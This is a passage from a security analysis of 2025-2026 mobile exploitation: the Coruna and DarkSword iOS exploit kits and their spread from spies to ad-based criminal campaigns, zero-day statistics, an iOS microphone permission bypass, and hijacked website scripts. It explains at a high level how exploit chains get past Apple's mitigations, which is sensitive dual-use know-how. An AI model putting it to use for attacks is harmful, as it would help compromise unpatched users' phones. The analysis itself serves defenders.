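Government support has not yet changed this. The UK's Digital Security by Design programme helped pay for Morello and much of the research, and the US government has also promoted CHERI. UKRI (2025), the UK's research funding body, reported that recompiling software for CHERI could stop every known memory-safety vulnerability, but the same report gives a range of 70% to 100% from actual analyses. The low end of Li and colleagues' results for kernels is lower still because revocation is missing.

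Software is further along than hardware. The CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, says more than 10,000 open-source packages are available for CheriBSD. But Android and iOS would each have to be adapted to CHERI, and a phone maker has little reason to pay for that work until it has a suitable processor.

CHERI now looks like a slow way to make phones memory-safe, although Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024), who include several of its designers, wrote that it might be the fastest path to widespread memory safety. If a company started work on CHERI today and took five years, as Apple did with MIE, its first CHERI phones would arrive at the end of 2031. Even if every other maker switched at the same time and owners replaced a quarter of all phones each year, CHERI would not reach 90% of phones until some time between 2035 and 2039.

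## What attackers used in 2025 and 2026: old chains, single bugs and no memory bugs at all

Calif and XBOW needed new bugs because they were attacking up-to-date phones, Macs and browsers. The people behind the largest known phone-hacking campaigns of 2026 mostly used chains that someone else had built, against phones without the latest updates. Many other attackers succeeded without a chain.

### Coruna: one kit, three kinds of user

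In February 2025, Google's threat researchers caught parts of an iPhone exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using. That summer they found the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites, which attacked vulnerable iPhones in any country.

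Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an exploit kit with five complete chains, built from 23 exploits, for iPhones running iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1. In one place, criminals had deployed a debugging version of the kit, which revealed the developers' name for it.

| What the exploit does | Number in the kit |
|---|---|
| Reads and writes memory in the browser's renderer | 5 |
| Gets past pointer authentication | 5 |
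| Escapes the renderer's sandbox | 2 |
| Attacks the kernel | 6 |
| Gets past the Page Protection Layer, a forerunner of the Secure Page Table Monitor | 5 |

Ten of Coruna's 23 exploits exist only to get past two of Apple's mitigations. Without those mitigations, the developers could have managed with 13, so hardening made the kit much more work to build. But they did that work once, and everyone who obtained the kit later got the bypasses with it. For a phone on iOS 17.2, the kit includes two alternative exploits for the Page Protection Layer, much as XBOW had backups for its Chrome chain.

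Apple had fixed all of the bugs by the time Google saw Coruna exploit them, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). In January 2024, Apple released the fix for the browser bug that works on iOS 17.2, but the criminals were still using that bug almost two years later.

Nobody outside the exploit trade knows how the kit changed hands, but Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. It also warns that several groups now have advanced techniques they can combine with newly found bugs. If an attacker's AI model finds a replacement for one patched bug, the attacker may therefore already have most of the remaining chain.

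### DarkSword: a chain that avoids a barrier

DarkSword, a newer kit, attacks iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google first saw it in November 2025 on a fake Snapchat site aimed at people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month it appeared in Turkey, in activity linked to the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense. In January 2026 another PARS Defense customer was using it in Malaysia. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna in Ukraine had switched to DarkSword there by December 2025.

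Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) lists six bugs that the DarkSword kit exploits, three of which attackers had used as zero-days. An attack on any one phone uses only five, because two of the six are alternative bugs in Safari's JavaScript engine, and the iOS version determines which one the kit uses. The attack then gets past pointer authentication and moves into Safari's GPU process, then a system service that plays media, and finally the kernel.

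Coruna needed five exploits for Apple's Page Protection Layer across the versions it covered, and DarkSword has none. The layer stops attackers from running machine code that Apple hasn't approved. DarkSword's developers never had to run such code, because they wrote every stage in JavaScript, including the spyware itself. The protection worked as designed, but it didn't force them to add another exploit. Counting the exploits needed to break a protection can overstate its value, because attackers may have an easy way to avoid it.

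The people using DarkSword did not always understand it. The group targeting Saudi Arabia had a loader that sent the wrong exploit to some phones. A Russian comment in the Ukrainian version suggests that its users didn't know whether the later stages still needed a particular setting. Both groups still ran the kit, so people can use an exploit chain without the skill needed to build one.

Two of the three spyware programs that Google found with DarkSword also delete crash reports. This slightly weakens the argument that memory tagging deters attackers because each wrong guess leaves evidence. An attacker who fails a few times and then succeeds might erase the evidence before anyone reads it, but one who never succeeds can't erase it this way because they have no code running on the phone.

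Coruna and DarkSword don't test MIE, because both kits support only iOS versions before iOS 26. The iPhone 17, the first iPhone with memory tagging, came with iOS 26.

### From spies to online ads

Both kits then leaked, and criminals began distributing them through ads, phishing and hacked websites. Roshan and Stein, of the advertising-security company Confiant, tracked one operation, which they call MoldyRoost. Between 12 May and 17 November 2026 they linked it to more than 480 advertising domains and found targets in over 47 countries. If someone tapped one of the ads on a vulnerable iPhone, the page that loaded could steal their messages, photos, saved passwords and cryptocurrency with no further action on their part.

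Roshan and Stein (2026) point out in *MoldyRoost* that MoldyRoost distributed exploits it had not written. Its software checked each visitor's iOS version and chose a matching exploit kit, and its accounting system recorded which advertising channel had brought in each stolen wallet.

Some attacks did not require a tap. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) describes an Instagram ad that started running a DarkSword variant while the user scrolled. Advertising platforms let buyers choose an audience by device and software version, so an attacker can pay to reach only phones where an old exploit still works. This also keeps the exploit away from updated phones, where it would fail and might attract attention.

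Criminals have improved the spyware more visibly than the exploits. In August, researchers at iVerify, a company that checks phones for spyware, examined a bank employee's infected iPhone and found a variant called P7 DarkSword. Schwarzenbach (2026) reports in *Gefahr für iPhones* that the variant stole data far more effectively but used no new vulnerabilities.

iVerify's free checks found 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans, and its business customers had 0.7 per 1,000. About three-quarters of all the infections it detected involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, as Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports. These rates probably don't apply to iPhones in general. People are more likely to scan a phone they are already worried about, which raises the rate, while spyware that removes its traces lowers it. iVerify also sells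 protection against these attacks. The split between criminals and governments is similarly uncertain, because the most expensive spyware is presumably the hardest to detect.

On 30 November, WhatsApp announced that over the coming weeks it would require everyone on a vulnerable version of iOS to update. Telegram had started warning its users a few days earlier. Neither company explained exactly what it had seen, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) considers the two leaked kits the likely cause. A rule like WhatsApp's could protect more people in a month than a new chip does in a year, though only against bugs that Apple has already fixed.

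### What reuse does to the cost of a chain

The earlier cost model covers the cost of building a chain, but reuse spreads that cost over many attacks. Suppose a chain costs $5 million to build (an invented figure). If one customer uses it on 50 people, the cost is $100,000 per target. With ten such customers, it falls to $10,000. If the kit then leaks and criminals use it on another 500,000 phones, the average falls to about $10.

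Hardening that makes the chain ten times as expensive raises the last figure to only about $100, and the criminals pay none of it. Hardening may still reduce their supply of kits indirectly, because fewer companies will build chains that cost $50 million. But one leak every year or two is enough to supply a mass-market operation as long as many people run old software. If a billion iPhones are in use and 2% are vulnerable to a leaked kit, criminals have 20 million possible victims.

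Reuse also makes exploit prices hard to interpret, because a seller who can supply the same chain to several customers may charge each of them much less than it cost to build. A broker's advertised price also doesn't show that any exploit sold for that amount.

AI could have its largest effect here by producing new kits from old bugs. Neither Coruna, which stops at iOS 17.2.1, nor DarkSword, which starts at 18.4, covers the versions in between. A comment in MoldyRoost's leaked code describes another kit, SilkPath, as filling the "post-Coruna gap", although Roshan and Stein did not find the exploit itself. Attackers can fill such a gap by exploiting bugs that Apple has already fixed. GLM-5.3 did this with fixed Firefox bugs at roughly $1,000 per exploit. An iPhone chain would cost more because it needs several exploits, but criminals who could build one with AI would no longer have to wait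 for a surveillance company to lose control of one.

Google's accounts of Coruna and DarkSword don't attribute any of the exploits to AI. The closest evidence of AI use is in the criminals' own spyware, where emojis and the style of some code comments suggest that a language model wrote those comments.

### The Sekoia campaign: a spy agency uses fixed bugs

Governments reuse old bugs too. On 4 November 2026, the French security company Sekoia described a campaign against visitors to certain websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* attributes the campaign, with moderate to high confidence, to APT29, a group that researchers widely link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

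The attackers hacked some of the websites directly and made copies of others. Between 27 August and 3 September they also controlled a script from Plerdy, a Ukrainian company that measures website traffic. They could use it to reach visitors to the thousands of sites that load it, including some about the army and military equipment, according to IntelFusions' *Russia's APT29 hijacks websites to hack unpatched phones* (2026).

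Sekoia recovered three chains by presenting the attackers' server with profiles of different phones.

| Target | Bugs in the chain | What the attackers took |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 16.7 | 2 | cookies |
| iOS 18.5 | 5, from DarkSword | messages, passwords, photos and most other data |
| Chrome 139 to 145 on Android, except 143 | 2 | Chrome data and Wi-Fi passwords |

The Android chain combined a Chrome bug with one in the driver for Qualcomm's graphics chip, another example of drivers being a weak area. The driver fix appeared in Android's August 2025 security bulletin, and Google fixed the Chrome bug in March 2026. Chrome updates separately from the phone's operating system, so an owner whose phone maker was slow to deliver the driver fix could still break the chain by updating Chrome. Needing two bugs therefore helps defenders regardless of how hard either bug is to exploit.

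Sekoia says vendors had fixed every bug before the campaign began. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, found one possible exception. Apple fixed one of the two bugs in the iOS 16.7 chain in May 2024, but the other doesn't appear in any of the three Apple security notices for iOS 16.7 that the community checked. Owners of older iPhones may have relied on a single fix to break the chain.

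It is unclear why a well-funded spy agency would settle for old bugs. It may have found enough unpatched phones among the people it wanted to spy on, or it may have wanted data from as many phones as possible and planned to sort through it later. Sekoia considers both possible, according to The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026). APT29 could also be saving zero-days for targets who keep their phones updated, so the campaign doesn't show that the group lacked them.

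The stolen cookies also matter beyond the phone because websites use them to keep users logged in. An attacker who copies one may be able to open the user's email without a password. Attackers can get the same access without an exploit. IntelFusions notes that Amazon disrupted an earlier APT29 operation that abused Microsoft's system for signing in to an account from another device.

### What counts of zero-days can show

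Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The total shows no surge from AI, but the year ended before models such as Mythos Preview were available.

The targets changed more than the total did. Business products accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, or 48%, the highest number and share Google has recorded, according to the news site TechInformed. The site also reports that, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups. The training organisation SANS lists Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti and VMware among the vendors with several zero-days each. Their products include firewalls and remote-access systems at the edge of company networks.

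Browsers made up less than 10% of the exploited zero-days Google tracked in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. According to VPNCentral's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast*, Google thinks browser hardening helped, but that attackers may also be hiding their work better. The count includes only detected attacks, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

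Mobile zero-days rose from 9 to 15, according to Briefly's repost of SecurityWeek's coverage. Many belonged to chains of three or more bugs, and if every attack had used three, 15 bugs would represent only five chains. A defence that forces attackers to use longer chains can therefore raise the count and make phones look less secure.

A count of zero-days is also a poor measure of how many victims attackers reach. Suppose that in one year attackers use a single firewall bug against 1,000 companies, a three-bug chain against 20 phones and stolen passwords against 5,000 other companies. The phone attacks would account for three of the four zero-days but only 0.3% of the victims. The count would leave out the stolen passwords, and it would also leave out the campaign Sekoia reported if vendors had already fixed all the bugs used in it.

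Other ways of measuring intrusions miss different things. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The list includes old bugs, so it has nearly all of those used in the campaign Sekoia reported, but it doesn't cover break-ins where an employee typed a password into a fake website. Companies that investigate break-ins see stolen passwords, but only at organisations that noticed a problem and could pay for help.

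### When one bug is enough

An attacker needs a chain only when something stands between the bug and their goal. In late 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in FortiWeb, a Fortinet product that protects websites, before a fix was available. The flaw gave them administrator access to devices exposed to the internet, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. That access already gave them control of the devices, so they did not need a second bug to escape a sandbox or take over the kernel.

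Phones sometimes have the same weakness. Google's review describes attackers exploiting a memory-safety bug in a Samsung image library that ran without a sandbox and lacked control-flow integrity. That one bug therefore exposed all of a person's photos and videos, according to Breached.Company's *Google Tracks 90 Zero-Days Exploited in 2025*.

Financially motivated groups used nine zero-days in 2025, close to the record. Some were in Oracle's business software, which criminals exploited in a large extortion campaign. These attackers want company data, and a server that stores it is often easier to reach than an employee's phone.

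AI may already be helping with attacks of this kind. Google reports that, for the first time, it found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that attackers will use AI wherever it gets them in, including on targets that need no chain.

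### The iPhone app that could listen without permission

An attacker can sometimes use a logic flaw instead of a chain. In November 2026, Nik Tsytsarkin of Meta's Red Team X, which looks for flaws in products Meta relies on, described one in iOS. It let an app record from the microphone after the user had refused permission. On the version Tsytsarkin analysed, the orange dot that indicates microphone use did not appear, and the phone's logs did not link the recording to the app.

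*Who needs permissions and the orange dot that never lit* (Tsytsarkin, 2026) describes how an iPhone app could bypass the permission check for recording audio. An app normally has to ask a system audio service, which checks the app's identity and whether the user has agreed. The kernel can give the service a reliable identity for each app, but the service accepted one that the app had supplied and could change. An app that claimed to be the audio service itself was allowed to record, because the service trusts its own requests.

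The service in this attack trusted the wrong source, but every memory access was legitimate. The service copied 32 bytes into a 32-byte space inside an object that was still in use. The tags would match under MTE, the access would stay within bounds under CHERI, and a programmer could have made the same mistake in safe Rust. None of these systems checks whether a program is trusting the right source.

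Exploiting the flaw required a malicious app on the phone and gave access to the microphone but not to messages or the kernel. That could still be enough for an attacker who wants to overhear a meeting. Without the flaw, the attacker would probably have to escape the app's sandbox and defeat the permission system, the kind of work that makes exploit chains expensive.

Apple fixed the bug in iOS 26.6.1 on 17 August. Phones that can't run iOS 26 got the fix ten weeks later, in iOS 18.7.11 on 26 October. That update also fixed a flaw that let an app use the camera without permission, according to The Hacker News' *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads* (2026).

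Tsytsarkin points to a similar 2014 bug in Apple's desktop system, in which a network service also trusted an identity that the caller had supplied. Developers have known the right solution for years, but someone still has to find each place where the code doesn't use it. Anthropic's tests on logic bugs suggest that AI models can increasingly do this search, for attackers as well as for Apple.

### Apps and scripts that people already trust

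Getting a malicious app onto an iPhone is difficult but possible. On 30 November, the Italian association Osservatorio Nessuno published *UltraMob* (2026), an analysis of spyware of the same name for Android and iPhones. The spyware's operators used phishing to persuade people in Italy to install it, with web addresses containing the names of phone companies such as TIM and Vodafone. The analysis links part of the operation to Robco, a previously unknown Italian spyware company.

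The iPhone version posed as a support app and stayed on Apple's App Store for six months, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026). People installed it themselves, so the company didn't need an exploit to get it onto their phones. An App Store app runs in a sandbox and should have access to much less data than spyware that controls the kernel. But a surveillance company that combined such an app with a flaw like the microphone bug could record its targets without using a memory-safety bug. There is no evidence that UltraMob did this.

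Attackers can also reach people through trusted websites. On 16 November, someone exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service that companies use to test changes to their websites, and added malicious code to its customers' scripts. The code reached visitors to sites run by at least 178 organisations, including CNN, the BBC and Zoom. It could copy card details as people typed them and replace cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's own.

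None of that required a browser bug. A script that a website includes is allowed to read and change the page, so an iPhone with every protection switched on would have run it. On iPhones, the code was also designed to load an exploit kit, which Roshan and Stein identify as Coruna and DarkSword. The monitoring company Report URI did not report any iPhone takeovers, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026). The attack could therefore threaten nearly everyone's card details, but only phones that had not been updated.

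### Where attackers still need new chains

An attacker who wants full control of an updated phone without the owner's help still seems to need a new chain. The leaked kits don't work on current versions of iOS. Coruna also stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, which suggests that its developers didn't think the attempt was worth the risk.

Some attackers do use new exploits. In September 2026 Apple fixed an out-of-bounds write in CoreGraphics, the part of its software that draws images and documents. Apple said someone might have used the bug in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on specific people whose phones ran versions before iOS 27. Tagging is meant to catch this kind of memory-safety bug, but Apple did not say whether any of the phones had MIE.

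The evidence is biased towards cheap attacks. A spyware company has good reason to use its best chain rarely and carefully, and researchers may never find it. Criminals who buy ads in dozens of countries are much easier to notice. Published reports may therefore overstate how often serious attacks on important people use old kits, though probably not how often attacks on the general public do.

That division may not last. MoldyRoost's code also names a fourth kit, GhostWave, for phones that already have the fixes for DarkSword. The code refers to an exploit for iOS 26.3, a version from February 2026 that also runs on the iPhone 17. The files that Roshan and Stein found did not include the exploit, so it may not exist or may not work. If it does work, criminals could attack phones with memory tagging, even those that have the DarkSword fixes.
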